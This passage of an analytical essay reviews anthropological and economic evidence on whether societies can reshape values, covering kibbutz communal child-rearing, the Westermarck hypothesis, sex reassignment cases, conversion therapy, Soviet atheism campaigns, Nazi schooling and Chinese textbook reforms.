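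Recent critics have focused on these categories. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* (2024) argues that psychologists overlook moral ideas specific to one place because they use general theories to look for common patterns. According to *Questioning origins* (2025), researchers who study how morality evolved find it hard to separate their evidence from their own moral beliefs. For example, some leave purity and obedience to authority out of "core" morality, while others include both. A list of universals depends partly on such decisions. Bloom notes that the seven behaviours don't include rules about sex, the treatment of the dead or hitting people, though these rules may be at least as widespread.

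None of this makes an inborn contribution unlikely. Like the monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers, children might learn to favour their relatives more easily than to treat everyone alike. But counting the societies that favour relatives can't show whether this is easy to learn or whether every society has a reason to teach it. A better test would be a community that tried hard to teach children to treat everyone alike.

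### Does "rare" mean "impossible"?

Societies that reject one of these values could exist without appearing in the sample, so the absence of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it looks, especially for fairness. Curry and colleagues found passages about fair division in only nine societies. If 28% of all societies condemned it, nine chosen at random would still all approve of it about one time in 20. For helping relatives, with passages from 47 societies, the odds would be the same if about 6% of all societies condemned it.

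A value that no society has ever held might still be possible. In 1700, no large state had outlawed slavery for everyone, and an observer could have wrongly concluded that human nature made abolition impossible. Mass literacy was just as rare for most of history, yet ordinary children learn to read once schools teach them.

Some rare values are probably rare for a good reason, though. Bloom mentions utilitarians, who deny that family ties have special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues suggest that such people may be trying to invent new morals that will fail because they don't support stable cooperation. They may be right, but their archive can't show it, because it mainly describes societies that lasted long enough for an anthropologist to study them. It therefore contains little evidence about moral experiments that failed and none about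 those nobody has tried.

### Shared concerns, different rules

Much of the apparent conflict in this evidence disappears when we separate what people care about from how they apply those concerns. Concern for relatives, fair treatment, status and loyalty appears on every inhabited continent. Societies differ widely in whom these concerns cover, what rules they support and which ones take priority when they conflict.

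The Machiguenga and the whalers of Lamalera differ most in the scope of their concern for others. Both look after their own families, but Machiguenga families depend so little on outsiders that until recently people did not have personal names, while in Lamalera a whale feeds people who took no part in the hunt. The Soviet state wanted to widen the scope of its citizens' concern, so the universal attachment to family doesn't by itself explain why it failed. But none of these societies comes close to the perfect selflessness the Soviet state wanted.

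Rules can differ so much that the same act expresses opposite things in different societies. In Lamalera, offering more than half is generous, while an Au villager may take it as an attempt to put him in debt. Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful, whereas the Maasai openly honour their warriors. Nearly all the societies in the archive respect property, but they disagree about whether women can own it and whether one person can own another. Someone who learned about morality from these ethnographies would find that nearly all the societies consider theft wrong, but that they agree very little about what counts as theft.

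The evidence on how societies rank values is the least systematic. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure ranking, but they had the impression that family came before the wider group in some societies and after it in others, and that the duty of revenge only sometimes outweighed the wish for peace within the group. Rankings can also differ within a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on their study, recalls that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow what is right even against his father.

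## Communal child-rearing, childhood betrothal and sex reassignment

The Israeli kibbutzim came close to teaching children to treat everyone alike. These collective farming villages, which date from the early twentieth century and drew on Zionism and Marxism, owned their property in common. Members received the same food, clothing, housing and pocket money whatever work they did. Until about 1980, most kibbutzim also raised children communally. Babies grew up in a children's house with others their age, under a trained caregiver. They saw their parents for two to four hours each afternoon and slept in the children's house.

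### The return of the family

The kibbutz founders hoped that communal kitchens, laundries and nurseries would free women from housework and from dependence on their husbands. The anthropologist Melford Spiro studied one kibbutz when it was thirty years old and again twenty-five years later. His *Gender and Culture* (1979) describes a "counterrevolution" in which marriage and the family regained their importance and men and women settled into different work. By the early 1990s, no kibbutz still raised its children communally.

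Spiro thought that cultural causes had contributed, but that sex differences that exist before any teaching had mattered more. He conceded that the data were too limited for a firm conclusion. The anthropologists Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher concluded more firmly in their 1975 book, *Women in the Kibbutz*, that evolution had disposed women to withdraw from running the kibbutz and turn to family life. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book drew on data about 34,040 members.

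Agassi (1989), in *Gender Equality*, replies that the kibbutz never tested equal roles. Women worked outside the home, but mostly at cooking, laundry and looking after other people's children, and men never took a full share of this work. The kibbutzim wanted many children and long refused to hire outsiders to care for them, so most women had to spend much of their working lives in child care. Teenage girls had to help in the children's houses, but boys did not until 1980, when one federation changed its policy. For years women complained about their narrow choice of jobs, and Agassi suspects this frustration led some of them to want more family life.

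This reply is convincing about work. A community that trains only its girls to look after children can't find out whether boys would have taken to it. Agassi concludes that the kibbutz neither supports nor refutes the biological theories, and that only an attempt to share child care equally could test them. Tiger and Shepher's theory also became harder to test when they later argued that communal nurseries had been the best way for mothers to protect their children in the harsh early years. The same maternal disposition could then explain both the children's houses and their disappearance.

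The reply is weaker for the children's houses, because the kibbutzim tried them for decades and on a large scale. Many of the parents who closed them had grown up in them. In a 1975 survey of six kibbutzim, more than half of the young women born there wanted children to sleep at home, and about a quarter preferred the children's house. The best rival explanation is that kibbutzim had become safer and families had bigger homes. Agassi adds that the move to home sleeping needed a majority vote in meetings where men were usually more numerous and more active, so mothers could not have brought it about alone. This is compatible with the idea that parents of both sexes like to have their children near them.

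### Equal shares and the people who left

Equal sharing had a different history. The economist Ran Abramitzky treats it as a form of insurance that members were free to abandon. Those who could earn a lot elsewhere had the most to gain by leaving, and in *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky (2007) found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave. He also compared kibbutzim after a financial crisis in the late 1980s hit some much harder than others. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept incomes more equal. Members who left gave up their share of the common property, so leaving a richer kibbutz cost more. Ideology also helped to keep incomes equal.

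In *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, Abramitzky tracked people moving into and out of kibbutzim. Those who joined had earned less beforehand than those who didn't, and those who left had more education than those who stayed. Stanford Magazine reports that most early arrivals had ideological motives and were too young for anyone to know whether they would contribute more than they received. People born on a kibbutz were less zealous and gave more weight to practical considerations.

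This pattern makes it hard to judge how well the kibbutz passed on its ideal. The founders had chosen kibbutz life, so their devotion is weak evidence of what the community could teach. Among their descendants, some who stayed must have believed in equal sharing, but others stayed because they would have been poorer outside. Those who left had not necessarily rejected the ideal. An engineer who moves to Tel Aviv for three times the income may still admire equal sharing but rank it below her family's comfort.

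### Children who grow up side by side

In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to sex with one another. He thought natural selection had produced this aversion because inbreeding harms offspring, and that it applies to anyone a child grows up with, related or not. Freud believed instead that incestuous desire is natural and that societies need a taboo to restrain it. Studying ordinary siblings can't settle the question, because they grow up both together and under the taboo. Researchers therefore looked for unrelated children who had lived like siblings.

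Shepher (1971), in *Mate selection among second-generation kibbutz adolescents*, studied the marriages of people raised in children's houses and reported that none of 2,769 marriages was between two people from the same peer group. He later reported 14 such couples, none of whom had spent all of their first six years together. He calculated that about 4% of marriages would be expected to be between peers, but 14 couples make up only 0.5%. He said that nobody had forbidden such marriages and that parents had even hoped for them.

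Taiwan is a harsher test because families there arranged the marriage in advance. In a "minor" marriage, a family adopted a girl, usually in her first months or years, raised her alongside a son, and later married the two. This was cheaper than a "major" marriage, in which an adult bride arrived with feasting and gifts, and it reduced the usual strain between a wife and her mother-in-law. A girl adopted as a baby had no say in this. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared more than 14,000 marriages and found that major marriages produced 25% more children than minor marriages, which had 2.5 times the divorce rate. Girls adopted at a younger age tended to have fewer children and were more likely to divorce, especially if they were adopted before the age of three.

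These couples may have had other reasons to be unhappy. People looked down on minor marriages, and ethnographers report that adoptive families routinely beat these girls, who may have resented the favoured son they had to marry. Mattison, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls*, examined registers covering 74,692 people and found, contrary to their hypothesis, that adopted girls were no more likely to die than others. This is evidence against the most severe neglect, but adoptive families could still have treated the girls cruelly without raising their death rate.

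Low status doesn't readily explain why the age at adoption mattered, since girls adopted at six had weddings no grander than those of girls adopted at six months. Girls adopted younger may have been mistreated for longer, which might explain it. The couples still had more than four children on average, so if Wolf was measuring attraction, growing up together weakened it but didn't remove it.

The main challenge to the kibbutz evidence came from *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009), which reports interviews with 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had lived with the same peers from birth until at least age six. Just over half (53%) said they had been attracted to at least one of these peers, and 43% had felt indifferent. Only two, both women, described anything like aversion. Men were far more likely to report attraction (24 of 32, against 8 of 28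 women), and many of the women explained that boys their own age had seemed immature.

Only three of the 60 interviewees had ever had a full sexual relationship with a peer. Half mentioned not wanting to damage the group. Others feared rejection by someone they would keep seeing every day, or had picked up the message that classmates should be like siblings. Earlier observers also described strong disapproval of romance within the peer group, and Shor and Simchai point out that Shepher's claim about parents' hopes rested on one parent's joke. Low rates of marriage between peers are therefore poor evidence of aversion, particularly as most of these young people met other possible partners in the army before they married.

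Critics replied that communal upbringing had loosened by the 1970s, so the younger interviewees had not fully experienced it. Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, answer that everyone in their sample had slept, eaten and washed communally until at least six, the age by which Shepher thought the effect was complete. The lack of a comparison with attraction to outsiders is a more serious weakness. Someone drawn to one peer out of six may still have found peers less attractive than other people, and some interviewees described a somewhat weaker attraction to peers than to outsiders.

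Shor and Simchai propose that close-knit groups suppress attraction because a couple would threaten the group. In their analysis, the odds of attraction were about 80 to 100 times higher in loosely knit groups than in close-knit ones. But they judged how close-knit a group was from the same interviews they used to measure attraction, and people in close-knit groups often described their peers as being like siblings. Westermarck would also expect little attraction in a group whose members felt like siblings, so the result doesn't favour either theory.

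*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) describes a later survey by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel, which had only 49 participants. Men were less attracted to the women they had lived with longest, but women showed the opposite pattern. Participants also rated how wrong various acts were, from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.8, and sex between two kibbutz classmates 8.9. Kibbutz children spent far more time with their classmates than with their siblings, so living side by side can't be the only reason participants judged sibling sex more wrong. Shor attributes the difference to the incest taboo. Lieberman has suggested elsewhere that children also recognise a sibling by seeing their mother care for the baby.

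Growing up together probably does reduce attraction, though by less than Westermarck thought. In Taiwan, the parents wanted the couple to be contented, but the upbringing they chose seems to have made that less likely. The children's own responses determined its effect, much as we would expect from Yudkowsky's detached lever argument.

### Boys raised as girls

David Reimer, an identical twin, was born in Canada in 1965, and a failed circumcision destroyed his penis when he was a baby. The psychologist John Money encouraged his parents to raise him as a girl. Surgeons gave him rudimentary female genitals, and he took female hormones at puberty. Nobody told him during his childhood that he had been born a boy, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *David Reimer and John Money Gender Reassignment Controversy*. Money led other scientists to believe that the reassignment had succeeded,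 and doctors cited the case in support of treating other infants the same way.

In fact Reimer was deeply unhappy as a girl. At 14 he stopped living as one, and his father told him the truth. From 1997 he spoke publicly about what had happened. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, he described his sessions with Money as torturous and abusive, and said they had left him with a lifelong distrust of doctors. He died by suicide in 2004, at 38.

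Reimer's case persuaded many people that upbringing can't create a gender identity, but on its own it is weak evidence. He had lived as a boy for well over a year before his parents began raising him as a girl. They knew his history, and the treatment could have made any child miserable. In 1998 Susan Bradley and colleagues described another Canadian who had lost his penis in infancy and whose parents began raising him as a girl at seven months. At 26 this person was still living as a woman.

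A larger group of children provides better evidence. Cloacal exstrophy is a rare pelvic defect that leaves genetic males with little or no penis, although they have normal male hormones before birth. For about 25 years, many doctors advised parents to raise these babies as girls. In *Discordant sexual identity in some genetic males with cloacal exstrophy*, Reiner and Gearhart (2004) assessed all 16 genetic males at their clinic, aged 5 to 16. Doctors had assigned 14 of them female at birth, surgically and legally, while the parents of the other two had refused.

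Eight of the 14 declared themselves male during the study. By the end, six were living as boys and five as girls, and three had an unclear identity. The two children whose parents had refused reassignment were living as boys. All 16 had moderate to marked interests and attitudes that the researchers considered typical of males. A related paper on 29 children, *Psychosexual development in genetic males assigned female* (2004), also found a marked male-typical shift in all those raised as girls.

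The law and their families had treated these children as girls since birth, so a late start can't explain the result as it might in Reimer's case. Their parents' doubts could have played some part, because parents who know that a daughter is genetically male may notice and encourage boyish behaviour. The children also came from a single clinic and had a serious illness. It would still be surprising if parental doubt alone had led more than half of them to reject the sex they were being raised as.

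Gearhart cautioned that the five who were living as girls were only just entering adolescence and might yet change (Beckman, 2004). But *Gender identity outcome in female-raised 46,XY persons with penile agenesis* (2005), a review of published cases of this and similar conditions, found that although genetic males raised as girls had a greater risk of later choosing to live as men, too many went on living as women for hormones before birth to determine identity completely. Upbringing seems to have had some influence on these patients, but nobody could predict or rely on it, and surgeons had made an irreversible decision on the assumption that it would be enough.

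### Attempts to change sexual orientation

Upbringing seems to have even less influence on whom people are attracted to. In 2016 J. Michael Bailey and colleagues reviewed seven published cases of genetic males whose families raised them as girls from infancy and who were old enough to report their attractions. All seven were attracted mainly to women, although most people raised as girls are attracted to men. The sample is small, but it is hard to see how their upbringing could have produced this result.

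Therapists and religious groups have also tried to make gay people heterosexual. Some gave patients electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea while showing them pictures of people of their own sex. Others relied on talking, prayer or group pressure. In 2009 an American Psychological Association task force reviewed the research since 1960 and found few rigorous studies. The better ones indicated that lasting change was uncommon. Some people learned to avoid acting on their attractions, but the attractions mostly remained. Patients also reported depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

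The best-known evidence that conversion therapy works came from the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who in 2003 published telephone interviews with 200 people who said their sexual orientation had changed. Many had come to him through organisations that promoted the therapy. In 2012 he apologised to gay people for the study, saying that he had no way of knowing whether the accounts were true. Some of the therapy's failures might be due to bad methods, such as electric shocks, which are a poor way to teach. But many patients badly wanted to change and spent years trying, so unwillingness is unlikely to explain the failures.

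The anthropologist Gilbert Herdt described a people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, whom he called the Sambia, whose customs required same-sex behaviour. When he began his fieldwork in the 1970s, men took boys from their mothers at about seven to ten years old and put them through a violent initiation. For years afterwards, the boys had to take part in sexual acts with older youths, because the Sambia believed that boys could not otherwise become men. The boys could not refuse, and the law in most countries would treat this as child sexual abuse. Yet nearly all of them later married, and most came to prefer women. Herdt thought only a small minority continued to prefer males.

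Sambia society expected men to marry and become fathers, and to give up the earlier practice once they had children. A man who felt differently had good reason to hide it. The adult outcome was therefore the one that the society taught, as well as the one that most men reach elsewhere, so the case does not prove that orientation resists culture, although writers often cite it as proof. It does show that a society can compel a behaviour for years, and give it sacred meaning, without creating a lasting desire for it.

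### Motives with a source of their own

In the clearest of these failures, the adults were working against a motive that had a source other than their teaching. Hormones before birth probably influence both gender identity and attraction, and puberty strengthens attraction whatever a child's teachers want. Because such influences act on every child anew, they would keep *a* in the transmission equation, the share of children who drop what their parents hold, high in every generation. Success with one generation would therefore do little for the next.

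Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the New Soviet Man assumes that selfishness works in much the same way. That is plausible for the part of selfishness that consists of preferring one's own children, and the closing of the children's houses fits this. It is much less plausible for many other things that societies teach. No known hormone makes people oppose votes for women or favour bribery, and even the number of children people want can depend on where their parents came from, as it does among daughters of immigrants to the United States. When a campaign to change such values fails, it may be because people would have to give up too much to live by the new ones.

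Equal sharing on the kibbutz looks like an ideal of this second kind. Most kibbutzim have since introduced unequal pay, but some still shared incomes equally long after the last children's house closed. The same communities had taught the same children both equal sharing and communal child-rearing. Equal sharing lasted longest where the kibbutz was rich enough to make staying worthwhile, while children's houses disappeared from rich and poor kibbutzim alike.

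## State indoctrination through schools and propaganda

Kibbutz members who tired of sharing equally could leave, and many did. Few Soviet citizens could leave their country, and their government controlled the schools, the newspapers and nearly every job. For about seventy years, it had far stronger means than any kibbutz of teaching people to put the common good before their own.

### The New Soviet Man

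The Bolsheviks expected socialism to change people as well as property. In 1924 Leon Trotsky predicted that the average human being would one day rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. The moral code the Communist Party adopted in 1961 was more modest, calling for conscientious work for the good of society. Children joined the Octobrists at about seven, the Pioneers at about nine and the Komsomol, the party's youth league, at 14. They learned to admire Pavlik Morozov, a boy who had supposedly denounced his father to the authorities. Adults did unpaid work on Saturdays, and newspapers celebrated Alexei Stakhanov, a miner who reportedly cut 14 times his quota of coal in one shift.

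In *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets*, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) report the best-known test of what Soviet indoctrination achieved. They telephoned random samples of people in Moscow and New York in May 1990, near the end of Soviet rule, and asked them the same questions. The Muscovites were somewhat less willing to accept money as a solution to personal problems, and they felt less warmly about business. But they were about as likely as New Yorkers to think price rises unfair, and about as concerned about income inequality. The two groups also differed little in how important they thought material rewards were for getting others to work hard. *Popular Attitudes towards Markets and Democracy* reports a repeat of the survey 25 years later, in which most differences between the two countries, and between the two dates, were again small.

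If the programme had produced New Soviet Men, Muscovites should have put much less weight on material rewards than New Yorkers did, so the survey is good evidence that the programme had failed by 1990. It can't show whether the programme had ever worked, because Soviet newspapers had been criticising the planned economy for several years by then, and nobody had put the same questions to Muscovites in 1950. The question about rewards also measures what respondents believe about people in general rather than their own motives. A selfless doctor could think that most of her colleagues work harder when they are paid more.

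### Forced atheism

The Soviet campaign against religion was more violent than the campaign against selfishness, and its results are easier to measure. The Bolsheviks seized church property and imprisoned or shot thousands of priests. Of about 50,000 Orthodox churches before the revolution, only a few hundred were still open in 1939. Schools taught atheism, and a League of the Militant Godless recruited millions of members. Yet in the 1937 census, taken at the height of Stalin's terror, about 57% of people aged 16 and over said they were believers. The government suppressed the results. The true share was probably higher, because some believers must have been too frightened to say so.

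The sociologist Paul Froese argues in *The Plot to Kill God* (2008) that demand for religion survived the suppression of the churches, and that official atheism, which had its own rituals, was a poor substitute. Survey data from after 1991 partly support this. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Russian adults who called themselves Orthodox rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008, while the share who attended services at least once a month rose only from 2% to 7%. Many Russians seem to have recovered a religious identity, which may be partly a national one, without returning to their great-grandparents' religious practices. The state's campaign against religion failed to make most Russians atheists, but it may well have ended regular churchgoing for most of them.

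East Germany used less force and had more success. Its government left most churches open, but from 1954 it promoted the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony for 14-year-olds, as an alternative to confirmation. Families who refused risked their children's chances of attending upper secondary school or university. Church membership fell from about nine in ten East Germans in 1950 to about three in ten by 1990. Religion did not recover when the pressure ended. In a 2008 international survey, about half of East Germans said they did not believe in God, compared with about a tenth of West Germans.

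The transmission equation offers one explanation. By 1990, most East German parents had no faith to pass on, so their children could acquire it only from other people (*b* in the equation), few of whom were religious. In Russia, Orthodoxy had remained part of national identity, and people could take it up again without having learned any doctrine at home. Poland's Catholic church was also a national institution, and it kept most of its members throughout communist rule. In Protestant eastern Germany, however, church ties were already weak in many places before the communists arrived.

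East Germany is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that human nature restores whatever a state suppresses. Even if people have an inborn leaning towards religion, it did not bring belief back within a generation after the government had interrupted its transmission from parents to children.

### East and West Germans after reunification

The division of Germany also allows researchers to study attitudes to the state. The occupying powers split the country in 1945 for reasons that had little to do with what people on either side believed, so living under different economic systems is the most likely cause of any differences between East and West Germans in 1990. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even allowing for the fact that East Germans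 had more to gain from redistribution. The gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longest. It was also shrinking, and they estimated that it would take one to two generations to close.

That forecast now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that the gap still existed 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. People born after reunification differed too, which suggests that parents were passing on their preferences. The transmission equation would predict this slowdown. If each generation closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, the early changes are the largest, and a forecast based on them would predict convergence too soon.

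None of this isolates the effect of teaching. According to NBER's summary of the first study, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, East Germans may have absorbed the virtues of communism at school or simply become used to a large public sector. Dates of birth help to separate these possibilities. Among East Germans born after 1971, those born later had completed fewer years of communist schooling when the Berlin Wall fell, although they had lived in the same country as their older classmates. In 1989 and 1990, before western lessons had replaced the old ones, each additional year of communist schooling reduced support for capitalism and reunification by several percentage points. More than two decades later, the effect was still visible among men but had disappeared among women. *Education public support for institutions and the separation of powers* finds that an extra year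 of democratic schooling, by contrast, raised East Germans' trust in the constitutional court, the parliament and the federal government.

Experiences outside school also mattered, even some with no obvious connection to economics. In *The Longlasting Effects of Experiencing Communism on Attitudes Towards Financial Markets*, Laudenbach, Malmendier and Niessen-Ruenzi used bank and brokerage records to study who buys shares. Decades after reunification, East Germans with happy memories of the old system, such as its Olympic successes, invested less and thought worse of financial markets than other East Germans did. A doctrine may last longer when people associate it with a good time in their lives.

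Such results may not reflect belief, as research on the East German army suggests. The Loop's *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats* estimates that conscripts received 600 to 1,000 hours of political education, with regular tests. Conscription began only in 1962, so the researchers could compare officials who had served with slightly older ones who had not. The former conscripts were more active in the system's organisations. But the researchers doubted that they had come to believe in the system, and thought it more likely that the training had taught them what their superiors wanted to see. In Kelman's terms, the army had produced knowledge and compliance without much internalisation.

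### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

Nazi schools taught hatred of Jews for only 12 years, but they did so in every subject. Membership of the Hitler Youth was compulsory, and 45 of the 105 pages in its training handbook were about race. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in 1996 and 2006 surveys of 5,300 Germans from 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if they scored at least 6 out of 7 on each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether Jews share the blame for their own persecution, and whether Jews exploit their status as victims for money.

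About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. They were 6 to 15 years old when the war ended. For the next half-century they lived in states that condemned Nazism, where an interviewer was more likely to disapprove of these answers than welcome them. Few other studies come as close to testing internalisation, because the pressure to hate Jews had ended decades earlier.

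People born in the 1920s had gone to Nazi schools too, and on a broader measure they were also more antisemitic than average. Yet the men among them were no more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth explain this by arguing that many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and so did not live to be surveyed. In support, they show that fewer men of that generation survived in places with more antisemitic activity before the war.

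The effect of Nazi upbringing also depended on where a child lived. In districts where parties with a purely antisemitic programme had won no votes in parliamentary elections between 1890 and 1912, being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4 percentage points. Where those parties had averaged 10% of the vote, Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply an increase of about 8 points. They attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit what one already believes. But a six-year-old has few prior beliefs about Jews. It seems at least as likely that parents and neighbours repeated what the teacher said in some towns but not in others.

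Voigtländer and Voth could not compare towns with more and less Nazi schooling because schools taught the same message everywhere. They attribute the antisemitism of people born in the 1930s to the schools and the Hitler Youth, partly because the local number of radios, cinema seats and party members made no difference. These people also lived through bombing, hunger and the loss of fathers as children, but it is hard to see why those experiences would have made them hate Jews, and even harder to see why the effect would have been strongest in places that had voted for antisemites before 1914.

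Voigtländer and Voth conclude that governments can change beliefs massively. That describes the change in the number of extremists better than the change in the generation as a whole. Nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites when surveyed. Averaged over seven questions about Jews, the generation scored 0.35 points higher than everyone else on a seven-point scale. A modest shift in a whole population's views can double the number of people at the extreme.

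### New textbooks in China

Before China rewrote its politics textbooks in the 2000s, the government stated in official documents which attitudes it wanted the new books to produce. Provinces switched to the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010. Within a province, students who started senior high school the year before the switch used the old books for all three years, while those who started a year later used the new ones.

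Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared students from the same province who had started high school just before and just after the curriculum switch. They then subtracted the difference between the same two year groups in provinces that had not yet switched, to remove any nationwide change.

| What the government wanted students to have | What changed |
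|---|---|
| Trust in officials, and a belief that bribery is rare | Both rose |
| A view of China as democratic, with doubts about unlimited democracy | Both rose |
| Doubts about free markets | Rose |
| A national identity that includes ethnic minorities | No clear change |
| Concern for the environment | No clear change, with a slight fall |

Where the textbooks had an effect, it was usually between 10% and 20% of a standard deviation. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, a summary of the study, puts the effect on the belief that China is democratic at about 25%, compared with 10% for having parents in the Communist Party. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) explains this rate as the effect divided by the share of students who would not have held the view under the old books. If half the students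 would not have trusted the courts under the old books, and the reform raised trust by 5 percentage points, the persuasion rate would be 10%. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. Studies of political television and radio have often found rates below 10%.

The share of students who rated their trust in local government 4 out of 5 rose by almost 12 percentage points, while 3 remained the most common rating. No exam had asked them this question, and the answers don't look like those of students simply repeating a textbook after passing an exam on it. Their trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change, so the books had not made them more trusting in general.

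Part of the effect may have come from the facts students learned. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new books knew more about China's local elections. Someone who learns that villagers vote for their village head may reasonably conclude that the country is more democratic than she thought. Although the books left a great deal out, changing a person's beliefs in this way is different from changing what she values.

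The students' behavior changed less than their stated opinions. Those who had used the new textbooks were less likely to have bought shares or bonds, but they showed no clear difference in political activity or in whether they had worked with students from ethnic minorities. Peking University students have few chances to be politically active, though. They also answered the survey while the government that wrote the textbooks was still in power, so the study can't show whether their new opinions would outlast that government.

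Research in other countries supports the idea that the content of lessons matters, not only the number of years spent in school. Lindskog and Carelli (2024) used changes in the length of compulsory schooling in 15 European countries to study support for autocratic leaders. They emphasise both the ideology in the curriculum and the convictions of the teachers. *The Anti-Left Legacy of the Pinochet Dictatorship*, a 2025 article on Chile, studies a regime that later fell. According to PoliSciData, a website that summarises political research, the researchers compared Chileans who were just young enough to be taught the military government's curriculum with those who had finished their education just before it was introduced, and asked them decades later whether they placed themselves on the left or the right.

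*Institutions, Education, and Religious Change* (2026) found that compulsory courses on Colombia's 1991 constitution had no detectable effect on how often people attended religious services or on whether they leaned right. A course on the constitution is unlikely to change either. Like the Chinese students' unchanged trust in banks, the result suggests that lessons influence students mainly on the subjects they cover.

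### Families that the revolution dispossessed

Mao's governments tried to stop families from passing on any of their advantages. In the Communist Revolution, officials took land from the rich and gave it to the poor. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, the authorities closed secondary schools and universities for long periods, and when these reopened, kept out the children of the old elite. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), Alesina, Seror and colleagues followed three generations in rural China. They identified the old elite, roughly the top tenth of families, by the labels "landlord" and "rich peasant" that officials had given the grandparents.

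The revolutions achieved their aims for one generation. Land inequality within counties fell from 0.5 to under 0.1, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one household owns everything. Landlords' children had no more land than their neighbours and, if anything, less education. In an earlier version of the paper, *Persistence through Revolutions*, Alesina and colleagues write that the population had also become more alike culturally. But by 2010, the landlords' grandchildren earned 16% more than other people and had completed about 11% more years of schooling.

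They also differed in their values. They were more likely to consider effort important to success, worked longer hours and took less leisure at weekends. Even teenagers who had not yet finished school or had a job showed the belief in effort. These differences were much stronger among people who lived with their parents, and absent among those whose parents had died early. Genes alone would not produce that pattern, because people who lose their parents early still carry their genes. The families seem to have taught these values, although children who live with their parents may differ from other children in many ways.

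If so, the cultural similarity of the middle generation needs explaining, because parents can't pass on a value they have lost. Perhaps they learned it from the grandparents and kept quiet about it while it was dangerous to sound like a landlord. Or perhaps they acquired it when they faced discrimination and found that their children would need to work harder than others to succeed. In either case, Bisin and Verdier's model predicts that parents will teach a value hardest when the society around their children won't.

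The old elite's connections survived along with their values. The elite recovered more in counties with strong clans, whose members could help each other find work or capital. The 16% gap therefore reflects connections as well as diligence, and nobody has yet worked out how much each contributed.

### Beliefs about institutions, and working for others

States seem to have had most success changing beliefs about groups and institutions, such as Jews, markets or the government, and least success getting people to work unselfishly. This may have less to do with the subject of a lesson than with how much effort or sacrifice it requires. Telling an interviewer that one trusts the courts is easy, while working hard for strangers takes time and energy every day, so the two are not equally easy to change or to measure. Two of the three questions about the environment in the Chinese survey asked students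 to accept a loss of income or jobs, and these attitudes did not improve. East German atheism also fits, since people who stay out of the church in Germany avoid its tax.

Evidence from outside Nazi Germany gives weaker, mixed support to the idea that teaching works best where it agrees with local attitudes. The contrast between Protestant East Germany and Catholic Poland fits this idea. In China, however, the new textbooks changed the views of students with Communist Party parents no more than those of their classmates, even though the two groups already held somewhat different political views. Agreement at home may matter most for small children, or for beliefs that parents talk about.

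Soviet citizens may never have come to value unselfish work, or they may have valued it but been too poor to act on it. The usual example is collective farmers, whose private plots took up only a few per cent of the country's farmland but produced about a quarter of its farm output by value. This does not prove that the farmers were selfish. For much of Stalin's rule the collective farms paid almost nothing, so even a farmer devoted to the common good would have had to grow her family's potatoes. The state did not trust devotion to motivate workers either. In 1931 Stalin attacked equal pay, and Stakhanov's imitators received bonuses and better flats.

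Giving people with different upbringings the same incentives can separate the two explanations. In the 1990s the economists Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann did this with students in eastern and western Germany. Each member of a group of three had a two-in-three chance of winning some money, and had to decide beforehand how much of any winnings to give to members who won nothing. The players were anonymous, and giving brought them no advantage. If eastern students had learned solidarity at school but incentives under communism had kept them from practising it, they should have been generous here. They gave less than the western students, and Ockenfels, Weimann and others found a similar gap about twenty years after reunification. The samples came from only a few universities, and the eastern students had also lived through an economic collapse. Even so, the result is evidence against the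 idea that schools had taught the value and bad incentives were hiding it.

Eastern Europeans may have learned from daily life the opposite of what communist schools taught. In 1997 Schwartz and Bardi compared the value priorities of teachers and students in eastern and western Europe. Eastern Europeans gave more importance to hierarchy and to keeping things as they are, and less to equality and voluntary concern for others, even though their schools had praised equality for forty years. Schwartz and Bardi explain this as adaptation to governments that watched people closely and punished initiative, where it made sense to be cautious, obey superiors and look after one's own. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument about AI rests partly on the Soviet failure, attribute that failure to human nature, but inborn selfishness would not explain why easterners cared less about equality than westerners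 did.

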